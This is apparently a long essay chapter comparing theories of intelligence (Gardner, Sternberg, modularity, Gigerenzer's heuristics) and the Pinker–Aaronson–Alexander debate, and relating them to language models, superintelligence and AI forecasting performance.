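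A machine may not need much self-knowledge to be powerful. In an earlier blog post on whether AI could replace diplomats, Gardner and Shinri Furuzawa argued that a computer diplomat would need to understand the people it negotiated with well, but that a sense of self could come later. They noted that Ronald Reagan had relatively little insight into himself, yet may have been more successful with the Soviet Union than the more introspective Barack Obama was with China.

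Gardner has since become more confident in AI. Big Think reports that in his preface to the 2026 edition of *Frames of Mind*, he puts the burden of proof on those who deny that language models understand. According to Harvard Gazette's *How AI could radically change schools by 2050*, he told a forum in 2025 that AI would soon do most cognitive work so well that doing it would be "optional" for humans. He meant the work of three of the five "minds" he had once urged schools to cultivate: mastering a discipline, synthesising information and creating. He thought the other two, ethics and respect for people, should stay with humans.

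Gardner (2026) refers in *The Fate of our Species in an AI-Infused Planet* to "the very real likelihood of AGI", by which he means systems smarter than human beings and perhaps than the whole human community. He insists that people must stay in charge of their own social and moral lives, however clever or even wise a machine seems.

This exception for ethics doesn't come from the theory of multiple intelligences. Gardner considered adding a moral intelligence to his list but decided against it, because people can use any intelligence for good or bad ends. Davis and colleagues cite Martin Luther King and Slobodan Milošević, who both had great linguistic intelligence and used it to call for civil rights and to incite hatred, respectively. By the same reasoning, a machine could have all eight intelligences and no morals. Gardner wants humans to keep making moral decisions even if machines surpass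 them intellectually, so his pluralism is not an argument against superhuman AI.

### Sternberg's analytical, creative and practical abilities

In 1994 Sternberg complained that there was "not even one empirical test" of Gardner's theory (quoted by Lubinski and Benbow). He had proposed his own alternative to *g* in the 1980s and went on to design tests for it. He defines intelligence by what people need to succeed in life, given their goals and culture. People use analytical ability, which is what IQ tests mostly measure, to compare, evaluate and solve well-defined problems. They use creative ability to deal with new situations and come up with ideas, and practical ability to apply what they know to everyday life and persuade others that an idea is worth pursuing.

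Gardner divides the mind by content, such as words, music or people, whereas Sternberg divides it by how people use it. Gardner regards the two theories as complementary and gives the example of linguistic intelligence, which people use to analyse a poem, to write one or to choose a greeting card. Sternberg thinks that all three abilities rely on some of the same mental processes, such as recognising that a problem exists, planning a solution and checking whether it worked, so his theory allows the abilities to be correlated. He still has to show that creative and practical ability make a difference that analytical ability doesn't account for.

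Sternberg and his colleagues measured practical ability mainly with tests of *tacit knowledge*, the knowledge people need in a job but nobody explicitly teaches them. A question might describe a new manager who wants a promotion and list things she could do, such as volunteering for a difficult project or complaining about a rival. The test-taker rates how good each idea is. The score depends on how closely these ratings match those of people who have succeeded in the field.

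In one study, Richard Wagner and Sternberg tested 45 people on a management training programme. Tacit knowledge correlated at 0.61 with their performance in business simulations, compared with 0.38 for IQ. The study doesn't clearly show that tacit knowledge is the better predictor, because with so few people the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.39 to 0.77 for tacit knowledge and from 0.10 to 0.61 for IQ. The participants were also probably more alike in IQ than the general population, which would have lowered the IQ correlation.

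### The Rainbow Project

Sternberg's largest test of the theory was the Rainbow Project, which he and his collaborators published in 2006. The College Board, which runs the main American university entrance test, the SAT, paid for the project. The researchers gave new tests to 1,013 students at 15 institutions and had the data needed to predict college grades for 793 of them.

Some of the tests used multiple-choice questions meant to measure each of the three abilities. For creative ability, students also wrote captions for cartoons, wrote stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers" and told stories aloud about collections of pictures. For practical ability, they judged how to respond to everyday problems at college and work, some of which they saw in short films.

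SAT scores and high-school grades together accounted for 15.6 percent of the variance in college grades. Adding the new tests raised this to 24.8 percent, equivalent to raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.50. Extra predictors always improve the fit a little by chance, but with 793 students, even ten useless tests would be expected to add only about one percentage point, so the 9.2-point gain is too large to explain that way. The results also showed that a different kind of test can usefully supplement the SAT.

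The gain is weaker evidence for three separate abilities. A trait can improve predictions of grades without being an intelligence, as conscientiousness does. If Sternberg's theory were right, the tests should also have formed three groups, one for each ability, but they did so only partly. The creative tasks formed one factor and the practical tasks another, but the multiple-choice questions formed a single factor, whether Sternberg had written them to measure analytical, creative or practical ability.

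Sternberg concluded that the format of a test strongly affects what it measures, and that multiple-choice questions are a bad way to measure creativity. Supporters of *g* can argue instead that there is little sign of three separate abilities when all three are tested in the same format, so the creative and practical factors may partly reflect skill at telling stories or judging filmed situations. Researchers could settle the matter by measuring each ability in several formats and checking whether scores for the same ability still correlate.

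### Brody, Gottfredson and Sternberg's replies

Three years before the Rainbow results appeared, the journal *Intelligence* published two long critiques of Sternberg's research. Nathan Brody reanalysed data from Sternberg's earlier multiple-choice test of the three abilities. He found that the three scores correlated with each other and with conventional intelligence tests, and argued that *g* explained most of what they could predict. Sternberg answered that the test was an early research version and that its format favoured analytical thinking. He also said the theory had other support, including experiments in which children learned more when teachers appealed to all three abilities.

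Linda Gottfredson criticised the claim that practical intelligence is a general ability distinct from *g* and at least as good at predicting success in life. She argued that Sternberg and his colleagues had based it on a few small studies of unusual groups, such as managers and academics, and had reported the results selectively. She also accused them of ignoring a huge literature on how well *g* predicts performance at work. Sackett and colleagues have since cut the standard estimate of the correlation between *g* and job performance, which makes that literature less favourable to *g* but doesn't affect her point about the small samples.

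Other research on similar tests supports her. Employers have long used *situational judgement tests*, in which applicants choose between possible responses to a problem at work. In 2005 Michael McDaniel and Deborah Whetzel pointed out that tacit-knowledge tests have the same format. They reported that scores on situational judgement tests usually correlate with both *g* and personality, and that the questions don't measure a single practical ability. Such tests may still help employers choose staff, but their usefulness isn't evidence for a second general intelligence.

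In reply to Gottfredson, Sternberg defended his whole research programme, which includes studies outside American workplaces. In one study, his team tested 85 children in a Kenyan village on their knowledge of local herbal medicines for parasites. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school subjects. Sternberg suggested that some families saw little use in schooling and preferred their children to learn practical skills.

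If he is right about the cause, the study is good evidence that academic tests can miss useful knowledge, but weaker evidence about ability. If two children learn equally fast, but one spends her time with a healer and the other in class, the first will learn more about herbs and the second more vocabulary. In Cattell's terms, they may have the same fluid ability but have invested it in different crystallised knowledge. The study also shows that the positive manifold depends partly on people having similar opportunities to learn.

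### Adaptive intelligence and Sternberg's view of AI

Sternberg has since moved further from conventional tests. In a 2019 article and his 2021 book *Adaptive Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence is the ability to adapt to the environment, and that we should judge it by how well it serves humanity's survival and common good. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century, but people with high IQs have not stopped climate change or war and have sometimes made them worse. On this view, someone who uses a brilliant mind to sell cigarettes or destroy a rainforest is not behaving intelligently.

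A machine that outwitted humanity and caused its extinction would have very little adaptive intelligence by Sternberg's standard, so that standard is of limited use for judging how dangerous a machine might be. Gardner avoids this problem by separating abilities from the purposes they serve.

In 2024 Sternberg published an article titled "Do Not Worry That Generative AI May Compromise Human Creativity or Intelligence in the Future: It Already Has". His main concern was the effect on people who let AI write and think for them, but he also doubted that the machines were creative. He described generative AI as replicative, able to recombine existing ideas but perhaps unable to produce the new ways of thinking needed for problems such as climate change and growing autocracy.

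Gardner and Sternberg disagree about AI and creativity. In *Keeping an Open—and Optional—Mind About AI*, an interview with Hess, Gardner expects AI to become so good at creative thinking that humans will do it only if they want to, though he allows that people might still write poems that no AI could. Neither man's theory settles who is right. If creativity is a separate ability, a machine that does well on exams may lack it but could still acquire it. Sternberg was also writing about the models of 2024, and later ones are much better at original work.

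### What the theories predict about AI

If Gardner is right, a machine should be able to improve greatly at language and logic without improving at music, movement or understanding people. Its builders might have to develop each intelligence separately. They could still build a machine with all eight intelligences, since his theory sets no upper limit on any of them and doesn't imply that strength in one requires weakness in another.

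The uneven IQ profiles of AI models such as GPT-4o fit this prediction, but they are weak evidence for Gardner's particular list of intelligences. Davis and colleagues say that an intelligence processes a kind of content, regardless of which sense delivers it, so a reader of Braille uses linguistic intelligence just as a listener does. By that standard, a model that solves a problem in words but fails the same problem in a picture may have good logical intelligence and poor visual perception. This seems to have been true of the Gemini models, whose scores on algebra puzzles in pictures caught up with their scores on puzzles in words.

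To test whether the eight intelligences are independent in AI, researchers would need many models and several tasks for each intelligence, much as Visser gave 200 people two tests for each. They would also have to decide in advance which intelligence each task measured. Her results don't predict what they would find, because human abilities may correlate for reasons, such as genes or schooling, that don't apply to machines. A company that trains a model only for conversation could produce one with high linguistic intelligence and no bodily intelligence, but this would reflect the company's choices rather than how abilities must be organised.

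Sternberg's theory predicts that a model can be excellent at analytical problems and poor at creative and practical ones. Chatbots' results on the human tests most similar to his have given this little support so far. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The chatbots' answers were more creative on average, although the best human answers matched or beat them. Justin Mittelstädt and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a situational judgement test about dealing with other people and compared them with 276 human applicants for pilot training. Three of the chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude, did significantly better than the applicants.

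The second result raises doubts about tacit-knowledge tests in particular. Tacit knowledge is supposed to be what people learn from experience and seldom put into words. A chatbot has no work experience and can learn only from what people have put into words or from feedback on its answers. Either much of this knowledge is available in writing, or the tests measure how well someone can recognise good advice, which is easier than acting on it for months with a difficult boss and incomplete information. A better test of a machine's practical ability would be to give it real work of that kind and compare its results with those of experienced people.

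## The mind as a set of specialised modules

One of Gardner's eight signs of a separate intelligence is that brain damage can destroy it and leave other abilities intact. In 1983, the year Gardner published his theory, the philosopher Jerry Fodor used the same kind of evidence in *The Modularity of Mind* to argue, more narrowly, that perception and language depend on *modules*, mechanisms that each specialise in one kind of input, but that reasoning does not. Evolutionary psychologists later argued that reasoning depends on modules too. Steven Pinker, one of the best known, draws on a similar view of the mind to argue that fears of superintelligence are confused.

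### Fodor's modules

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) uses this example to explain what Fodor called *informational encapsulation*, meaning that the visual system can't use what the person knows. Fodor considered this the most important of nine typical features of a module. Modules are also fast, usually taking half a second or less, and automatic, so English speakers can't choose to hear English as mere noise. Each handles a narrow subject, such as faces or grammar, and breaks down in a characteristic way.

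Encapsulation may be less strict than Fodor thought. When a cough hides the missing sound in "The _eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel". If the sentence ends with "orange" instead, they hear "peel". The meaning of the sentence seems to change what they hear. Fodor's defenders reply that many such effects change people's judgements about what they perceived, rather than perception itself.

Fodor thought reasoning couldn't work like a module, because a module has no access to most of what a person knows, and any fact might bear on any belief. A juror deciding whether a witness is lying may need to know about eyesight, bus timetables or the witness's divorce, and nobody could list the relevant facts in advance. People also judge how plausible an explanation is by comparing it with much else that they believe, which a module couldn't do.

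### Massive modularity

In the 1990s Leda Cosmides, John Tooby, Pinker and others argued that the mind is modular throughout. *Modularity in cognition*, by Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, notes that this claim covers reasoning, judgement and decision-making, which Fodor had excluded. Cosmides and Tooby compared the mind to a Swiss Army knife, with separate tools for problems such as finding food and choosing a mate. *In defense of massive modularity* (Sperber, 2001) calls the version it defends "an extremist thesis". The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that the mind is "massively, but by no means wholly, modular".

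Part of the disagreement with Fodor is about what "module" means. For Barrett and Kurzban, a module is any mechanism specialised for a function, and Carruthers doesn't require modules to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. Fodor's argument about reasoning therefore doesn't refute them, but their claim is also weaker than it would be if they used "module" in his sense.

Cosmides and Tooby's main argument against a general learner is that it would face too many possibilities. Suppose someone can choose one of 100 actions each minute. There are 10,000 possible sequences for two minutes and 10¹²⁰ for an hour, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A mind with no built-in idea of what to try would never find the few sequences that lead to food or a mate. A general learner would also learn some things too late to use them. For example, the children of siblings are more likely to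 be unhealthy, but our ancestors couldn't have discovered this by trial and error before choosing a partner.

The argument shows that a learner has to ignore most possibilities, but not that it needs a separate mechanism for each kind of problem. The philosopher Richard Samuels points out that a few general mechanisms could draw on a library of specialised knowledge. He also notes that a mechanism can have access to everything a person knows without searching all of it, much as people use libraries without reading every book.

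### The Wason selection task

The best-known experiments on massive modularity use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason invented in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule to be tested is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

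The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose A alone, or A and 4, and usually only about one in ten gets it right.

People do much better with some social rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students in Florida to imagine enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Four cards each showed one person's drink or age: beer, Coke, 16 and 22. Of 40 students, 29 correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although none of them had solved the abstract version.

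Familiarity might explain this result, so Cosmides (1989) invented an imaginary tribe with a rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three-quarters of her participants answered correctly when the story presented cassava as a prized food reserved for married men, who had tattoos, but only about a fifth did when the rule merely described people's habits. She also reversed the rule, so that a man with a tattoo must eat cassava. Most people still looked for men who ate cassava without a tattoo, even though such men don't break the reversed rule. Cosmides concluded that people have a mechanism specialised for detecting cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions.

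Sperber himself, with Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto, proposed the rival explanation in 1995, arguing that people turn over whichever cards seem relevant. "If there is a vowel, there is an even number" draws attention to vowels and even numbers, while a story about under-age drinking draws attention to the combination that breaks the rule. A non-social rule should therefore become easy if the story makes exceptions to it interesting and simple to picture. When they tested this with a story about a faulty machine that printed numbers and letters on cards, more than half of the participants answered correctly. Sperber and Girotto later added that many social versions change the question from whether a rule is true to who is breaking it.

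Sperber's explanation is simpler and covers both kinds of rule, but it does not easily explain the results of R.M., a patient with extensive brain damage. Valerie Stone and colleagues (2002) found that he got 70 percent of problems right when the rules were about precautions, such as wearing safety gear for dangerous work, but only 39 percent when they were about social exchange. On Sperber's account, violations should be equally relevant in both cases. One patient is weak evidence, though, and even a well-established cheat detector would not show that the whole mind is made of modules.

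### Injuries, brain scans and other animals

The evidence for specialisation from brain injuries is clearest in perception and language. Some patients can't recognise faces, others can't see motion, and others lose complex grammar, while their remaining abilities are largely normal. But separate functions can share some brain tissue. A region once thought to be only for faces also responds to cars and birds, and Broca's area, long associated with speech, helps people recognise actions.

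Brain injuries also suggest the existence of a more general system. The neuroscientist John Duncan has studied a *multiple-demand network*, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become active during many kinds of difficult task. *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions* cites evidence that damage to these regions particularly harms fluid intelligence. Lesion studies link fluid intelligence to this network rather than to the language system, according to *Integrated brain connectivity analysis with fMRI, DTI, and sMRI*.

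Most earlier lesion studies were small and inconclusive. A larger one, *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, gave Raven's matrices, a test of abstract patterns, to 227 patients with damage to one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal damage did worse than healthy people, and the deficit was larger when the damage was on the right. This is good evidence that some parts of the brain matter much more than others for reasoning, but it supports the frontal half of Duncan's network better than the parietal half. It also fits Fodor's division between specialised perception and more general thought. The result most naturally suggests that *g* reflects a bottleneck, as in process overlap theory.

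Many other animals have a general factor, which we wouldn't expect if general ability depended on human language or schooling. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* summarises several experiments in which mice did five learning tasks. The scores correlated positively, and the first factor accounted for 38 to 43 percent of the variance, close to the human figure. Most of the bird species tested gave similar results. Song sparrows were an exception, with two factors, but their scores may have been too unreliable from year to year to be conclusive.

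The evidence from primates is weaker. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* found a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, but it explained little of the variance in each task. *A Modular Mind?* reanalysed data from seven species, including chimpanzees and gorillas. The kind of task and the animal's species each accounted for 17 percent of the variance, and consistent differences between individuals accounted for very little.

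Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik reviewed this research in 2017 and concluded that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to show that the factor measured it, especially in primates. They proposed that minds contain *primary* modules, which develop automatically with fixed content, and *secondary* modules, which form when an animal learns a skill so well that it becomes automatic, as reading does for people. Both kinds can look equally specialised in an adult, so finding a specialised mechanism doesn't show that it evolved for that purpose.

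In a published commentary, Franck Ramus objected that Burkart and colleagues treated general intelligence as a single thing that evolution had to select, when it might emerge from many abilities, each useful in its own right. The animal data can't show which view is right, for the same reason that human correlations can't. Even when two species have similar factors, the causes may differ. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* raises the possibility that animals rely more on associative learning in these tests and humans more on rules.

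### How modules and *g* can both exist

A modular mind is a claim about the design that people share, while *g* describes how people differ. Suppose everyone's mind consisted of ten modules that never exchanged information. Each module's performance might depend partly on the health of the whole brain, which nutrition and harmful mutations affect, and partly on something specific to that module:

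$$\text{score}_i = \text{brain health} + \text{specific quality}_i$$

If all these quantities vary independently, each with a variance of 1, every score has a variance of 2. Any two scores share only brain health, which contributes 1, so their correlation is 0.5. A psychologist would therefore find a strong general factor in this population, even though nobody in it has a general reasoner.

Conversely, a thousand exact copies of an all-purpose mind would show no *g*. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population sample, not how general any individual is.

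### Pinker's argument against superintelligence

Pinker believes in both modules and *g*, and thinks neither gives any reason to expect superintelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published their first exchange on the subject in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*. Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Legg and Hutter, whose definition is very similar, added up performance across environments, but Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He expected "better and better gadgets", such as translators and self-driving cars, and asked who would care whether the best automatic driver was also a good babysitter.

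His conclusion doesn't follow from the definition, since one system can pursue many goals in many environments, as any human does.

Aaronson answered with a thought experiment about a computer that simulates Einstein's brain a thousand times faster than the original. Given what Einstein knew in 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity within hours. Together with similar simulations of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and thousands of others, it would soon dominate intellectual life. Aaronson thought most people would call that superintelligence, even without an exact definition.

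Pinker replied that Einstein was not a genius in many areas, including world politics, and that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories to check, a computer a thousand times faster can cover only about ten more bits. Aaronson pointed out that the simulated Einstein would have the real one's talent for finding shortcuts as well as extra speed. He was right, since the real Einstein didn't check every theory either.

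Pinker's stronger objection was that science has to wait for experiments. If thinking and experiments each take half of a project's time, making the thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the project's speed. This limit is important in medicine but much less so in mathematics or programming.

Aaronson's friend Sarah Constantin then asked why *g*, which Pinker defends, couldn't extend beyond the human range. Pinker's answer, published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), compares *g* to a magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with better engines often have better sound systems, but that doesn't explain how engines work or how to build a supervehicle. Pinker is right that *g* doesn't show engineers how intelligence works or how to build more of it. He also compares superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone would recognise them, but no single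 physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and nobody could get them all by taking more steroids.

Aaronson replied that Pinker's comparison with Superman treated superintelligence as a meaningful idea and left only the question of whether it was physically possible. Human brains have to fit through the birth canal and run on little energy, so Aaronson saw no reason to think they were near the physical limit of intelligence. The comparison also doesn't rule out enough to support Pinker's argument. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that detect X-rays, and nothing prevents one system from controlling both.

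The argument resumed in autumn 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), but repeated that it was a mistake to treat intelligence as a quantity of power that runs from animals through humans to machines. Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be better still, and that at some point they will exceed humans. He reminded Pinker that in 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop making silly mistakes. GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, but an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

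Pinker's failed prediction counts against his confidence that scaling would produce only better gadgets, but not against his view that intelligence consists of mechanisms. Alexander's argument from progress doesn't depend on *g*. His additional evidence from animals is weaker because it relies partly on comparisons between species. According to the tamarin study, abilities may correlate across species without a shared mechanism.

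Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). His position on this point seems unchanged. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awards him a point for "calling intelligence a mechanism, not an elixir", which is much the same contrast Pinker drew in 2022.

### What language models show about general learners

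Language models are a good test of the claim that a general learner must fail. A typical model begins training with random connection strengths and no built-in grammar, arithmetic or psychology. It learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, yet after training it can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems.

A language model can learn despite the number of possibilities because training doesn't try them one at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates how a small change to each connection would affect the error, then adjusts all the connections together. Almost every word in the training text also provides feedback, whereas our ancestors might have waited years to learn whether a decision was good.

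This refutes the general claim, but not Cosmides and Tooby's account of human evolution. A model can learn from a book that the children of siblings are more likely to be unhealthy. Its training text was written by people whose minds may be full of modules, and it needs far more words than a child does. In 2022 Pinker estimated that GPT-3 was trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Later work has narrowed this gap. In the BabyLM Challenge of 2023, researchers trained models on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child hears by early adolescence, and the best could usually tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

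Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that language models, like people, did better on Wason's task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. These models have no evolved cheat detector, so learning alone can produce an effect of this kind. But the models may have learned it from human writing, so the result can't show how people acquired it.

A general learner can also develop specialised parts during training. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for them in 18 language models with a method that neuroscientists use on people. They identified the units that responded more to sentences than to strings of meaningless words. Disabling those units greatly reduced the models' performance on language tests, while disabling randomly chosen units did not. They also looked for equivalents of Duncan's multiple-demand network and of the brain regions people use to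 think about other minds. Some models had them, but the results varied widely between models.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced individual calculations inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Parts of these pathways were also active in quite different texts, such as when the model worked out a journal's year from its volume number. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal features for the meaning and separate ones for the language of the answer. The researchers' methods gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples may not be typical.

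Such findings fit Pinker's description of intelligence as a collection of mechanisms better than the idea of a single substance that a system can have more of. But they also undermine his expectation of separate gadgets. One general training process produced both the adding pathways and the concept of smallness shared by three languages inside a single system, without anyone designing them. Some of these parts serve many tasks, so improving a shared part could improve several abilities at once.

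## Ecological rationality and the no-free-lunch argument

Some researchers doubt that a single way of reasoning or learning could be good at everything, even though one training process can give a language model many abilities. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer bases this doubt on the success of simple rules of thumb, or *heuristics*. In his theory of *ecological rationality*, whether a strategy is rational depends on how well it fits the environment. He thinks people have an "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics and choose one to suit the situation. Many of these heuristics can be applied to any subject, unlike an evolved module for detecting cheats.

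### Choosing between two cities

The best-known of these rules is *take-the-best*, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*. Suppose we want to know whether Dortmund or Münster has more inhabitants. We rank the available cues by how reliable they are and go down the list until one distinguishes the two cities. Then we choose the city it favours and ignore the rest. Being the national capital is an excellent sign of size, but neither city is the capital. The next cue might be having a football team in the top division. Dortmund has one and Münster doesn't, so we correctly choose Dortmund.

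The same cues give the wrong answer for Leverkusen and Münster. Leverkusen has a famous football team but about half as many people as Münster. Münster's large university would have counted in its favour, but we stopped before considering it.

A cue's *validity* is how often it is correct among the pairs it distinguishes. If four cities out of ten have top football teams, there are 24 pairs in which only one city has a team. If that city is larger in 20 of these pairs, the validity is 20/24, or 83 percent.

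*Multiple regression*, a standard statistical method, uses every cue. It calculates a weight for each one, allowing for overlap between cues, and adds up the weighted values. Another simple rule, *tallying*, counts how many cues favour each city and gives them all equal weight.

### The contest on 20 data sets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 data sets. The tasks included predicting which of two Chicago high schools had the higher drop-out rate, which stretch of road had more accidents and which person had more body fat. Guessing would have been right half the time.

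When the methods had already seen the answers, regression got 77 percent right and take-the-best 75 percent. On new cases, regression dropped to 68 percent and take-the-best only to 71. These scores come from the blogger Jason Collins's review of the book that reported the contest (*Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and the ABC Research Group’s Simple Heuristics*). *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports that take-the-best used an average of 2.4 cues per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying also predicted better than regression. But a rule that tried the cues in random order did about three points worse than regression, so it matters which cues people ignore.

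The contest put regression at a disadvantage that these averages don't show. Only two of the data sets had more than 100 cases, and many had between 10 and 30. Collins complains in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Gut Feelings* that regression had to estimate weights for 18 variables in the drop-out task from about half of 57 schools, too few for reliable estimates. The researchers had also reduced every cue to a yes or a no. When regression could use the actual numbers, it tied with take-the-best at 76 percent. Bayesian networks, a more elaborate method, beat take-the-best by three percentage points.

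The simple rule did better in later tests. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that, on the city task, it predicted better than several machine-learning methods, including a small neural network, no matter how many cities those methods had learned from. A simple rule can therefore beat a complex one, at least on small data sets.

### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain this by dividing a method's average squared error into three parts:

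$$\text{total error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

If we apply the same method to many samples of data, its *bias* is the difference between its average prediction and the truth, and its *variance* is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. *Noise* is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose a simple method of predicting temperatures is 2 degrees too high on average and has a variance of 1, while a more flexible method has no bias but a variance of 9. Leaving out noise, which is the same for both, the simple method's mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5 and the flexible method's is 9. With ten times as much data, each variance shrinks to about a tenth. The errors are then about 4.1 and 0.9, so the flexible method is more accurate.

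Gigerenzer and Brighton show a similar effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to samples of 30 days. More complicated curves matched the samples more closely, but a fairly simple curve with at most three turning points best predicted other days. The complicated curves had also fitted chance variation in the samples, a mistake statisticians call *overfitting*.

The advantage of take-the-best comes almost entirely from low variance. The rule ignores overlaps between cues, which are hard to estimate from a few cases. When Gigerenzer and Brighton modified the rule to allow for overlaps, its accuracy on the city task fell to about the level of the complex methods. But in one artificial environment, the modified rule did better than the original.

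They conclude that a mind is better off with specialised heuristics than with one general-purpose tool that has many adjustable parts, but this is too strong. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, showed that the simple rules are extreme cases of a more general method that combines the data with a *prior*, an expectation the learner has before seeing any data. If the prior is that all cues matter about equally, strengthening it moves the method from essentially ordinary regression, where the data alone determine the weights, to tallying, where the data don't affect the weights at all. Strengthening a different prior, that cues don't overlap, similarly moves the method from regression to take-the-best.

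On all 20 data sets from the 1999 contest, a prior of intermediate strength predicted best. Giving uncertain information less weight worked better than throwing it away. Parpart and colleagues also found that take-the-best's lead over regression could disappear with more data. In predicting which of two houses had sold for more, take-the-best did better than regression after 20 training comparisons but worse after 100.

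Their test identifies the best strength with hindsight, but a real learner would have to choose it in advance, perhaps by trying different strengths on data it has set aside. Still, their result weakens the case for a toolbox. If simple rules and regression are settings of one method, a general learner can adjust the setting instead of switching tools.

### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer's broader claim, which he calls the *stable-world principle*, is that complex algorithms do best when a problem is well defined, there is plenty of data and the future resembles the past. He thinks human intelligence evolved to cope with uncertainty.

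His favourite example is Google Flu Trends, which he describes in *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, an excerpt from his 2022 book published in Behavioral Scientist. Google's engineers tested 450 million algorithms to find the one that best predicted doctor visits for flu from people's searches. The chosen algorithm had learned that flu is a winter disease, so it missed the swine flu outbreak of spring 2009. The engineers responded by increasing the number of search terms from 45 to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks, and Google closed the project in 2015.

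Gigerenzer and his colleagues tried predicting that each week's share of visits would be the same as the previous week's. Over eight years, these predictions were off by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google's. The previous week's figure is a good guide because flu rates usually change gradually, but a complex algorithm could use it too. Their smaller error may therefore be due more to up-to-date information than to simplicity.

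In the Kanebridge News interview *A Psychologist Explains How AI and Algorithms Are Changing Our Lives*, Gigerenzer accepts that deep neural networks are better than humans at stable games such as chess and Go. For unstable problems such as predicting a virus, he advises, "keep your hands off complex algorithms". His article *Psychological AI* recommends building human heuristics into computer programs instead. If he is right, AI could be superhuman at games and still be poor at anticipating wars, elections and its opponents' plans, which would make it much less dangerous.

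### AI forecasts of world events

Forecasting tournaments are a good test of this claim, because each election or war differs from the last and there are few to learn from. In the second quarter of 2025, professional forecasters at the website Metaculus beat a team of AI bots by about 20 points per question, on a scale where 0 is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that their lead was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. A lead that small could easily be luck, but four of the ten professionals still did better than every bot.

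In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs another test called ForecastBench, compared AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting events. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters and several systems. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

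Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. The complaint about dates applies less to the Metaculus results, because Metaculus's professionals are still competing.

Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy the market prices they receive with the questions. Forecasts by an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* found that no entry had reliably beaten the price, though Cassi's system came close. The superforecasters' median forecast also came close without reliably beating it, so the market questions don't show that humans have better independent judgement.

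The best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but they may still be worse at conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had found a clear weakness there about a year earlier, and that experts he consulted thought AI was still behind superforecasters. He also writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. His example is that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year. This supports Gigerenzer's point that the past is a poor guide in an unstable field, but not his view that humans cope better.

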